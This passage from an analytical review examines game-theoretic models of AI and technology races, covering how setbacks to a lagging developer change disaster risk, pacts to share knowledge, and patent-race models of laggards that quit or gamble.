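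The other two cases involve small gaps. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite program, had a failed launch in December and succeeded in January. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret, and no rival raced against it. Both cases fit the model, although Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. Unlike the model's disaster, a failed launch also does not harm every country.

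Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the US government could forecast how long the work would take, and it went on to spend heavily and take safety risks. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen too, and the effects of the two can't be separated in a single case.

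The Manhattan Project is also the paper's closest example of a setback for a laggard. In a footnote, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the model, by contrast, a leader takes more care when it sees its rival fall back.

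## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model: when a laggard gambles and when it waits

The model by Stafford and colleagues lets a laggard wait, unlike the static models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues also directly compare a close race with one that has a leader and a laggard, which is almost the same as asking what a setback does.

Their paper is also less finished than the other two. It is a draft from November 2022, marked preliminary, with its proofs in online appendices. Its entry on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website mentions no journal version, and no later version seems to have appeared.

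### How the race works

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. Nothing a state does changes this probability, so a laggard can't catch up by spending more or working harder.

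In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A state at level 1 can build only a weak version, while a state at level 2 can build a weak or a strong one. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build causes a disaster with probability δ0. If a state at level 2 deploys the weak version instead, the probability falls to δ1 because the state understands that version better.

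An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ1 for the weak version and a lower probability σ2 for the strong one. The race then continues to the next period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster, so the race ends safely once either state reaches that level.

If both states deploy in the same period, the state with the stronger version goes first. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides the order. The other state deploys only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

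The payoffs are 0 for a win, −e for a rival's win and −1 for a disaster, with e always below 1.

Stafford and colleagues draw one of their charts with δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. If σ1 is 0.86, which is within the range their assumptions allow, an attempt has these chances:

| Who deploys what | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard (level 1), weak version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
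| Level 2, weak version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2, strong version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

A laggard that deploys at level 1 is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It may still deploy if enmity is high enough.

### A test for the gamble

Suppose a developer expects to lose V, on average, if it waits. If it deploys, it loses 1 with probability δ, loses nothing if it wins, and faces V again if the attempt fails harmlessly. Its expected loss is δ + σV, which is smaller than V when

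(1 − σ)V > δ

V depends on the developer's position. If both developers are waiting at level 2, each wins half the time, so V = e/2. Deploying the weak version then pays off when e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

A laggard that is almost sure to lose has a V close to e, and its only version carries the full risk, δ0. It therefore gambles when, approximately,

e(1 − σ1) > δ0

This approximate test is calculated from the model and does not appear in the paper. In the example, 1 − σ1 is 0.14. At an enmity of 0.7, the left side is 0.098, which is below 0.11, so the laggard waits. At an enmity of 0.9, it is 0.126, which is above 0.11, so the laggard gambles.

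The difference follows from the table above. At an enmity of 0.9, a 3% chance of winning raises the laggard's expected payoff by 0.027. The 11% chance of disaster lowers it by only 0.011, because a disaster is just 0.1 worse than the defeat the laggard expects anyway. At an enmity of 0.7, the same chance of winning adds 0.021 and the same chance of disaster subtracts 0.033.

The test is approximate because the laggard might still catch up, which it does about 5% of the time in this example, and because the leader could cause a disaster itself. Solving the whole game gives a threshold at an enmity of about 0.79, where e(1 − σ1) is 0.111 instead of 0.11. If the laggard had a better chance of catching up, the test would overstate its willingness to gamble.

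### Proposition 2 and the effect of a setback

The paper's second proposition compares total disaster risk when both developers are at level 2 (a tie) with the risk when one is at level 2 and the other at level 1 (a gap). The result depends on e(1 − σ1), the left side of the test:

- If it is at most 2δ1, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and neither race carries any risk.
- If it is between 2δ1 and a threshold τ, the laggard waits, and the tie is riskier than the gap.
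- If it is above τ, the laggard deploys, and the gap is riskier than the tie.

The lower boundary is the condition derived above for two developers who are level. Stafford and colleagues give only a range for τ, from 2δ1 to 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1. In the example, that range is 0.02 to 0.15, and the approximate test puts τ near δ0. The proposition holds if δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate and α is either very low or very high. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Stafford and colleagues also found the pattern in numerical calculations over a wide range of other values.

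A setback that knocks one of two level developers down to level 1 turns a tie into a gap. With the example's numbers, it has these effects:

| Enmity | e(1 − σ1) | Laggard after the setback | Laggard's own risk per attempt | Total disaster risk before | Total disaster risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | waits | no attempts before or after | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.098 | waits | 1% before, no attempts after | 6.8% | 6.7% |
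| 0.9 | 0.126 | gambles | 1% before, 11% after | 6.8% | 41% |

At an enmity of 0.7, the setback makes the laggard stop deploying but hardly makes the race safer. The leader alone keeps trying the weak version, with the same odds on each attempt, so the race takes longer but ends in disaster about as often. The setback noticeably lowers the risk only if the leader also decides to wait, which happens at enmities between about 0.14 and 0.16. In that range, total disaster risk falls from roughly 7% to 3.5%.

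At an enmity of 0.9, the setback multiplies the total risk by six. The laggard causes about 37 of the 41 percentage points. Gambling raises its chance of winning from 2.5% to 11%, and it prefers that to a much safer race that it would almost certainly lose. An attack that knocked the laggard back and also raised enmity from 0.7 to 0.9 would make it switch from waiting to gambling.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives the opposite result for similar levels of enmity, with a setback usually lowering the total risk. This is partly because their leader can take more precautions when its lead grows, while the leader here is already using its safer version. Their race is also decided once, whereas here the laggard can try again every period, and any attempt can end in disaster even if the laggard never comes close to winning. When both developers deploy, the race here lasts three to four periods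 on average.

A setback could also slow the laggard's learning instead of reducing its knowledge. The paper gives both developers the same α, but the game is easy to solve if the laggard is permanently stuck at level 1. The leader can then take its time, because the laggard can't catch up. If enmity is below 0.786, both developers wait, the leader reaches level 3 and there is no disaster. Above 0.786 the laggard gambles, and at an enmity of 0.9 the total disaster risk is 42%. The approximate test is exact in this case, since a laggard that waits is certain to lose. So a permanent halt to the laggard's learning would be much better than a temporary loss of knowledge if enmity is moderate, and no better if it is high.

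### The frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues compare the developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut corners if they might be caught, because they can win honestly. Runners far behind accept that they can't win and give up. Those slightly less far behind can still win, but only by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues call a laggard in this situation "frustrated" and consider it dangerous if it is also capable.

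The picture doesn't fit the model perfectly. A race ends once a developer reaches level 3, so the only gap that matters in the basic model is the one between levels 2 and 1, and a laggard can't fall further behind. A laggard is hopeless in this model if its weak version hardly ever works, meaning 1 − σ1 is low. If enmity is 0.9 and 1 − σ1 is 0.12 instead of 0.14, e(1 − σ1) is 0.108, and the laggard waits.

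A laggard that waits holds back its technology but keeps doing research, and it will deploy if it catches up. It gains nothing by leaving the race, because research takes no resources in the model.

The effect of a setback therefore depends on what it destroys as well as how much. The worst case is an attack that destroys the laggard's understanding of the technology but leaves it with a usable weak version, because the laggard is then behind and still has something to gamble with. If the attack also ruined the weak version, the laggard would wait. An outsider would find it hard to predict which outcome an attack would produce.

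### Why the leader may rush too

A gambling laggard may cause a disaster in any period, and the leader would suffer from it too. The leader can prevent this by winning first. If it deploys the strong version, it gets the first attempt and is more likely to end the race before the laggard tries again. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because waiting seems more dangerous.

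The leader in the example doesn't rush, because the strong version would raise its chance of winning an attempt only from 13% to 14% but its chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 11%. If σ2 were 0.695 instead of 0.75, the strong version would win 19.5% of the time, and the leader would use it against a gambling laggard with an enmity of 0.9. Total disaster risk after the setback would then be 45% instead of 41%. The same leader would use the weak version against a level rival, so in this case the setback makes both developers more reckless.

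This happens only in a narrow range of σ2, at least with these other numbers. Above about 0.70, the leader doesn't rush, and below about 0.69, two level developers would already be using the strong version.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The risk δ0 is on the right-hand side of the test, so making the technology safer can persuade a waiting laggard to gamble. With an enmity of 0.7, a laggard waits when δ0 is 11%. If researchers cut δ0 to 9%, the laggard deploys, and total disaster risk rises from 7% to 34%. Economists call this risk compensation: people take more risks when each one becomes smaller.

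The paper's own illustration uses a race with a low enmity of 0.3 and much more effective technology (σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25). One developer is already behind. The table gives the total disaster risk for three values of δ0, calculated from these numbers:

| δ0 | Laggard | Leader | If the laggard catches up | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | both use the weak version | 4% |
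| 19% | waits | uses the weak version | both use the strong version | 10% |
| 15% | deploys | uses the strong version | both use the strong version | 16% |

Making the technology even safer would eventually reduce the total risk, because the developers are already deploying everything they can and cannot become less cautious. The same is true of a laggard that is already gambling. In the earlier example, at an enmity of 0.9, cutting δ0 from 11% to 9% lowers total disaster risk from 41% to 34%.

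Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it over a more dangerous one. Following this advice is risky without knowing δ0 and e, which nobody has measured for AI. If a laggard was going to gamble anyway, withholding a safety advance would only make its gamble more dangerous.

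### How far the result holds

In one of the paper's several extensions, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The two main results still hold, because states still have a reason to cut corners to win, but the leader no longer has to rush to prevent its rival's accident. Stafford and colleagues' example of mostly private risk is the US military's quick move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

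Another extension removes the assumption that level 3 is safe. Developers at that level then face the same trade-off as everyone else, and the model can compare a large gap with a small one. Under conditions similar to the basic model's, a large gap is the most dangerous if enmity and the weak version's performance are both high, and the safest if either is low. This extension is the paper's closest match to a setback for a developer that is already behind, and it shows no general tendency for a bigger gap to make the race safer.

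With three developers, the race is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity or performance is fairly low, and safest with all three evenly matched when both are high. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement. In that range, setting back one of three evenly matched developers could reduce the risk, even though setting back a second would raise it.

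If even the weak version is quite dangerous at level 2, tied developers don't deploy at all, so a tie carries no risk. A setback then either leaves the race as safe as it was or makes it dangerous.

These results are best cases, since the paper always picks the safest equilibrium. When the temptation to cut corners is moderate, a worse equilibrium can also exist. A setback might move the developers to it by changing what they expect of each other, but the model can't show that.

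The model leaves out effort, which seems a more serious gap. A real laggard that lost half a year of work might hire more people, buy more chips or steal its rival's results. Stafford and colleagues leave this for future work, along with races that end because the laggard gives up, as in some economic models of patent races. They expect corner-cutting in such races to be worst when the laggard is about to drop out, because extra effort then makes the most difference. If so, a setback that almost drives a laggard out would be especially dangerous.

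### The warning about changing the gap on purpose

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries should do if the United States and China became more hostile and one of them led in some autonomous weapon. If the laggard was ready to gamble, the model suggests that other countries could reduce the danger either by helping it catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard would stop trying.

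Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn that changing the gap between leader and laggard may not be the best option, even for countries outside the race. They think it may work better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying. In the model, lowering enmity never raises the minimum disaster risk, while widening the gap can raise or lower it. They see the analysis mainly as a way to recognize dangerous moments in a race.

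The warning applies more strongly to sabotage. An attacker who wanted the laggard to give up would have to set it back far enough, and a smaller setback could create the frustrated laggard that the attack was meant to prevent. Openness could also backfire. If states can easily steal each other's secrets, a frustrated laggard may catch up and take fewer risks, but a hopeless one may become capable enough to gamble.

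### Paying a laggard to stay out

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a companion model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. This paper is also a draft marked preliminary.

Two states do research on AI. In each period, a state that does research incurs a cost of 1 and may make a discovery, which brings economic or military benefits. Any discovery that takes a state beyond the existing frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the loser worse off in every later period. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

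Because research is costly, a laggard can gain by leaving the race, which it could not do in the other model. If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that falls far enough behind stops doing research, even if the leader offers it nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is, and only a pact can stop it.

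Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same until the leader reaches transformative AI. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets a steady supply of knowledge that the leader has already tested, the leader is sure to win, and fewer accidents happen because only one state does risky research.

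When the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the pact holds only at intermediate gaps, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call the Goldilocks effect. In their numerical example, the gap has to be exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

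A setback could therefore make a pact possible or destroy one. If the laggard falls from one discovery behind to two, both sides gain from a pact that the laggard would have refused before. If it falls from two to three, the leader abandons the pact and the laggard returns to research. The laggard's accident risk then rises from zero, and the expected accident damage to each state doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 per period. For other parameter values, the pact can hold at more than one gap, so the exact numbers matter little.

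When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in the same example from 4 to 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it, but the leader isn't worried enough about losing to share anything.

Offering the laggard money to stop racing often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. With money, the gap keeps growing, and the leader will eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal while it still has a chance in the race. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again. For some parameter values, however, only money works.

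A pact can hold even when one side can hide its progress from the other, though in a narrower range of conditions. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and in another, the leader can hide its discoveries and hands over one piece of knowledge at regular intervals.

The paper's historical example is again the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first US-Soviet drafts banned only the spread of weapons. Several countries that were close to being able to build a bomb objected, and the final 1968 text promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these countries were close enough to be a threat but not so close that they refused a deal.

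Some of the evidence they cite is less favorable. One historian they discuss denies that the United States meant the treaty as such a bargain, and several studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, whereas the leader in the model shares its knowledge partly because it might still lose.

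## Economic models of research races: quitting or gambling from behind

In Stafford and Trager's model of a pact, research costs money, so a laggard saves by stopping. Economists had studied the decision whether to stop since the early 1980s in models of patent races, in which companies pay to develop an invention and only the first to finish gets the patent. Most of these models predict that a company that falls far enough behind slows down or quits, but another group of models, mostly from the 2000s, predicts that it gambles.

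The two groups give opposite answers because the laggard makes a different choice in each. In the first, it chooses how much effort to make. In the second, its effort is fixed and it chooses how variable its results will be, for example by betting on an unlikely idea instead of a routine one.

### A laggard that quits

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth 100. The research consists of separate steps, and the two companies are always equally likely to be the next to complete one. The leader needs two more steps to win. The laggard must pay 25 to stay in the race but can quit at no cost.

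A laggard that needs three more steps wins only if it takes at least three of the next four, which happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely sequences. One that needs four must take at least four of the next five, which happens in 6 of 32.

| Steps the laggard needs | Chance of winning | Expected winnings | After paying 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (level) | 0.50 | 50 | +25 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 31 | +6 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 19 | −6 |

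If each setback moves the laggard back one step, it stays in the race after the first and drops out after the second. It would still have an almost one-in-five chance of winning, but that chance no longer justifies the cost of continuing.

The result is much the same if the cost builds up during the race. Suppose each company pays 10 for every step, whichever company takes it, and can quit at any time. The laggard's position is then worth 25 when it needs two steps, 2.5 when it needs three and nothing when it needs four. It stays after the first setback but will quit if the leader also takes the next step.

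### How a tiny lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a laggard may also quit when its chances are nearly as good as the leader's. In the paper's first model, a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with the time it has spent on research. Research is profitable for one company alone, but unprofitable if two companies both keep going until one succeeds. A company that stops cannot come back.

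If one company starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol for a tiny quantity. If both companies continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make a profit even against an active rival. It would then never quit, and the laggard, still facing a loss, would have to. The laggard could profit only if the leader gave up first. Since both can see that this won't happen, the laggard leaves at the start.

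The laggard in this model could still win by luck, but it can never become the favorite, because the leader always has more experience. Fudenberg and colleagues show that competition survives if leapfrogging (overtaking a rival in knowledge) is possible.

One way for a model to let a lagging company overtake the leader is to split the research into two stages. A less experienced company may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, and the old leader may then quit. The company behind therefore has a reason to stay in the race, at least for a time.

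Secrecy can also allow it. In each period of the third model, each company makes no effort, advances one step or sprints two steps, and sees its rival's choice only afterward. A sprint costs more than twice as much as a single step. The table gives the model's solution when the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10, a sprint costs 30 and the leader needs one more step.

| Laggard's position | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Laggard's chance of winning |
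|---|---|---|---|
| Level | sprints | sprints | 50% |
| One step behind | sprints 40% of the time, otherwise quits | sprints 40% of the time, otherwise takes one step | 12% |
| Two or more steps behind | quits | takes one step | 0% |

When the laggard is one step behind, neither side can safely be predictable. If the laggard were sure to quit, the leader would save money by going slowly, and the laggard could then catch up by sprinting. If the leader were sure to sprint, the laggard would quit.

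Sprinting only costs money in this model. If it also meant skipping precautions, a setback would make both developers safer, because the laggard would be less likely to sprint and the leader would have less need to. A more valuable patent would not change what either company does when one is two steps behind. As the delay before companies see each other's work approaches zero, even a laggard one step behind always quits, so a laggard that can hide its work has more reason to keep going after a setback.

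### Slowing down, and races without an end

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players racing to a finishing line for a prize they cannot share. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on the size of the gap and on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. This suggests that a setback may not settle the race if the laggard wants to win much more than the leader does.

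When the same two economists added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), they found that the leader makes more effort than the laggard and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) reached the same conclusion about a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. In both papers, the race would become less intense if the laggard suffered a setback and more intense if it got help catching up.

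A company can also quit merely because it suspects it is behind. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), two companies don't know whether the first stage of a project is solvable, and each can hide its success from the other. The longer a company works without success, the more it doubts that a solution exists, and after a certain time it quits. If research is expensive and the problem is probably solvable, two competitors are less likely to finish the project than one company working alone, because the fear of being behind makes them quit too early.

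These races all end when somebody wins. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) instead models two companies that innovate repeatedly, where each company's position depends on how many more innovations it has made than its rival. Competition is not always fiercest when the companies are close together. A company invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead. It also invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and to stop its rival from pulling away for good. A setback could therefore make a laggard try harder if it makes the rival more likely to pull away for good.

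The version that fits AI depends on what the developers are racing for. Companies that release a new model every few months are in something like Hörner's race, but a state that expects one breakthrough to give it a decisive advantage believes it is in a race with a finishing line.

### A laggard that chooses a long shot

A developer that wants to catch up can also change what it works on. Suppose two developers will compare their systems in a year, and the one with the better system wins. The leader will improve its system by 10 points. The laggard can choose a safe project that also adds 10 points, or a risky one that has a 20% chance of adding 40 points and otherwise adds nothing. The risky project adds only 8 points on average.

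| Laggard's position | Chance of winning with the safe project | Chance of winning with the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 20% |
| 20 points behind | 0% | 20% |
| 35 points behind | 0% | 0% |

When the developers are level, the safe project is better. After a setback of 20 points, the laggard would certainly lose with the safe project, so it takes the risky one even though it expects to make less progress. At 35 points behind, neither project is enough to win. The laggard would then choose a project with a 5% chance of adding 100 points, if one were available, even though the average gain is only 5 points.

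Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which, in a race that goes on forever, the leader uses the safe technology and the laggard uses the risky one because it has nothing to lose. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, isolate this effect by assuming that the players' choices change the variance of their relative position but not its average, so taking a risk doesn't improve a player's position on average. Patient players still play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. They also find a condition under which both players, including the leader, choose risk.

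In these models, the laggard has more to gain by closing the gap than it has to lose by falling further back, and the reverse is true for the leader. An earlier paper by the same economist, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), illustrates this with two companies that have fixed research budgets and must choose between two methods. If both use the same method, it works for both or for neither. Suppose the better method works 50% of the time and the other 40%. If both companies use the better one, the gap never changes. If only the laggard switches to the other, it catches up by a step in 20% of periods and falls back a step in 30%.

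The switch makes the laggard fall further behind on average, but it is the only way to catch up. The leader wants to copy the laggard, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race, while the laggard wants to differ. Each therefore tries to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader chooses the better method more often. This holds only if the two methods are almost equally good. If one is much better, both companies use it.

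So a setback could push a laggard toward an unusual research method, but that method need not be more dangerous than the leader's. In Cabral's models, the gamble risks only the laggard's own progress.

### Gambling for resurrection

Economists say an insolvent bank is "gambling for resurrection" when it makes reckless loans in the hope of recovering. Somebody else often bears the losses.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 90. If it invests safely, the depositors get 90 and the owners get nothing. A risky investment would turn the 90 into 120 with a probability of 30% and into 50 otherwise, an average of 71. The owners would keep 20 if it succeeded, so they expect to gain 6. The depositors, or the government that insures them, expect to lose 25 compared with the safe investment. The owners prefer the risky investment because the law doesn't make them repay what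 the bank cannot.

Political scientists use the same idea to explain why a government that would fall after a defeat may escalate a war it is already losing. Its leaders have little more to lose personally, even though more of their soldiers may die.

A lagging AI developer is in a similar position if most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. The comparison is weaker for the disasters in the other race models, which ruin the laggard too.

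### Laggards that can gamble or quit

Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) combines the two families. (A Hail Mary pass is a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.) Two competitors each pay a constant cost to stay in the race. Each can progress at a steady speed or make risky moves, which change the variance of its progress and may also change the average. The leader may win the prize at any moment, and a competitor that drops out cannot return.

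While it remains in the race, the laggard always takes the risky move, no matter how low its average return. If it played safe, the leader could also play safe, the gap would never change, and the laggard would be paying to stay in a race it would lose. The laggard quits when the gap becomes too large.

Suppose the leader would win after a little over two years on average, the prize is worth nine times the yearly cost of staying in, and the discount rate is 5%. Risky work is as fast as safe work on average, but after a year it typically leaves a developer about a year's progress ahead of or behind where safe work would have left it. Under Liu's equations, the laggard quits when it is about 17 months behind. A laggard that is 12 months behind therefore keeps gambling after a 3-month setback but quits after a 6-month one.

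If the prize were twice as large, the laggard would stay in the race until it was 25 months behind. If the risky work were half as variable, the laggard would quit before it was 9 months behind. Liu notes that without any variance the model gives the older result, in which the laggard quits at the smallest gap.

If the risky move has a somewhat better average return than the safe one, the leader also gambles when the laggard is close to quitting, because a little more progress would drive the laggard out. A setback that brings a laggard close to quitting could therefore make both developers take more risk.

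*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models a lagging company that can choose between standard techniques and an unconventional method. The further behind the company is, the more it has to spend on learning the standard techniques. The unconventional method is less likely to work, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the company switches to the unconventional method. From then on, its effort no longer falls as the gap grows, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further ahead.

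Andrews takes his example from research on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. In the 1980s, most experts expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in organic compounds and would have needed a long time to catch up. They tried a class of metal oxides instead and set a new record.

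If the unconventional method becomes cheaper, laggards that are far behind work harder, but competitors that are close together work less hard because falling behind is less bad.

### What a shared disaster changes

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that the older patent-race models include no disaster that threatens all competitors. The models of variance described here don't either, and adding one changes the predictions of both kinds of model.

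In the first example, the leader needs two more steps and the prize is worth 100. Suppose enmity is 0.9, so a safe victory for the leader is worth 10 to the laggard, whether or not the laggard has quit. A disaster is worth 0. Careful research costs 25 and cannot cause a disaster. If the laggard skips precautions, the cost falls to 15, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins both developers. The leader is always careful.

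| Steps the laggard needs | Value of careful research | Value of careless research | Value of quitting | Laggard's choice | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (level) | 30 | 29 | 10 | careful research | 0% |
| 3 | 13 | 15.5 | 10 | careless research | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 10 | quits | 0% |

A laggard that could choose only its effort would stay in the race after the first setback and quit after the second. When it can also choose to be careless, it is careless between the two setbacks. Carelessness saves it 10 however far behind it is, but a disaster costs it less when it expects to lose the race. This is the frustrated laggard from the model of Stafford and colleagues, except that here it can quit.

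The risk of disaster can also make the laggard quit sooner. If there were no precautions and all the laggard's research carried the 20% risk at a cost of 25, staying in after the first setback would be worth only 5.5, and the laggard would quit at once.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that quits is still in danger from its rival's accidents while the rival continues. A laggard's exit therefore reduces total disaster risk only if the laggard was adding to that risk or the leader slows down in response.

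In the example with two projects, the risk of a shared disaster discourages the gamble. Suppose the risky project has the same 20% chance of adding 40 points but also a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while the safe project has no risk of disaster. By the test from Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard 20 points behind gambles if enmity is above 0.33, which is the 10% chance of disaster divided by the 30% chance of either victory or disaster. If the only project that can close the gap has a 5% chance of success and is equally dangerous, enmity must be above 0.67.

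A laggard with an enmity of 0.5 would then gamble when 20 points behind but play safe when 35 behind. If disaster were impossible, it would gamble at 35 points too. The smaller setback raises both its own risk and the total risk from zero to 10%, while the larger one raises neither.

### Conditions that favor quitting or gambling

A laggard has more reason to quit when research is expensive. In the first example, with no disaster and a rival's victory worth nothing to the laggard, it would quit after one setback if it had to pay 35 instead of 25, but would stay until the third if it had to pay only 15. But this is true only if quitting saves the money, which it may not for a developer that has already bought its computers or built its data centers.

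Quitting is also more likely when leapfrogging is difficult. If progress comes mostly from accumulated experience and the leader can see what its rival is doing, the laggard cannot expect to pull ahead. It stays in the race if it might discover a shortcut or be able to work in secret.

A good second prize favors quitting if the laggard can collect it without competing. If the leader's victory were worth 40 to the laggard in the first example, the laggard would quit after the first setback, because winning would add only 60. A good second prize also favors quitting when the laggard can skip precautions, as in the table above. With enmity at 0.6, a developer is careful when level with its rival and quits after one setback, so it never becomes careless.

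In Liu's model, a competitor that drops out gets no second prize, so a prize for the loser keeps the laggard in the race. An organizer with enough money can keep both competitors in forever by making the two prizes almost equal. Similarly, a company that sells the second-best AI model may still earn a lot, but only if it keeps developing new ones, so those earnings give it a reason to stay in the race. A pact that pays a developer to stop, like the one in Stafford and Trager's model, encourages it to leave.

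The gamble is more attractive to a laggard when a long shot costs no more than ordinary research, when its average return is almost as good, or when skipping precautions saves a lot of money. In Liu's model, a better risky option also keeps the laggard in the race for longer.

A laggard is also more likely to gamble if other people bear the harm. In the example with two projects, if an accident hurt only outsiders and the laggard only lost the race, the laggard would take the risky project at any enmity above zero. Liability for accidents could change that choice, but only if the developer could pay; the bank's owners in the earlier example did not have to.

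The gamble is more attractive when second place is worthless, though the laggard may still quit if research is expensive enough. With an enmity of 1 in the example with precautions, a laggard that needs four steps would expect a payoff of 0 from careless research, the same as from quitting. If careless research cost any less, the laggard would stay in the race and take the risk.

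## Models from 2026 in which developers can slow down or stop

The patent-race models don't include a disaster that would harm every developer, so a leader has little reason to hold back. Stafford and colleagues let a leader delay deployment but fixed the speed of its research. Several models from 2026 let developers choose how fast to work, or whether to work at all. In these models, a setback that puts one developer behind can also end a truce in which both were going slowly.

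### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any moment, and the rate of disaster stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the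 threshold. If the firm pauses above the threshold, its existing system stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), where α is larger than β. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time.

Racing instead of keeping to the threshold raises a firm's speed by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. A firm whose rival will race whatever happens gains more from racing, (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. The equilibrium depends on how these two gains compare with the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as costly as the actual, rising rate does:

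- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms race, and no Markov equilibrium keeps them on the threshold.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the pacing equilibrium, two firms tied at the threshold both advance at speed g, and there is no danger. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it. If that distance is zero, the leader stays at the threshold, and if it is infinite, the leader races forever.

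### Why the laggard's racing adds no risk

In this model, only the most advanced firm's capability affects the rate of disaster. A laggard that works faster earns more without changing the danger, and since development costs nothing, full speed is always its best choice. Speed also helps the laggard indirectly, because the sooner it catches up, the less the leader loses by waiting for it.

When one of two pacing firms suffers a setback, it doubles its speed from 0.5 to 1, but its own contribution to the risk stays at zero. The firm isn't gambling, because it would choose the same speed however large the gap is, and it stops racing once it has caught up.

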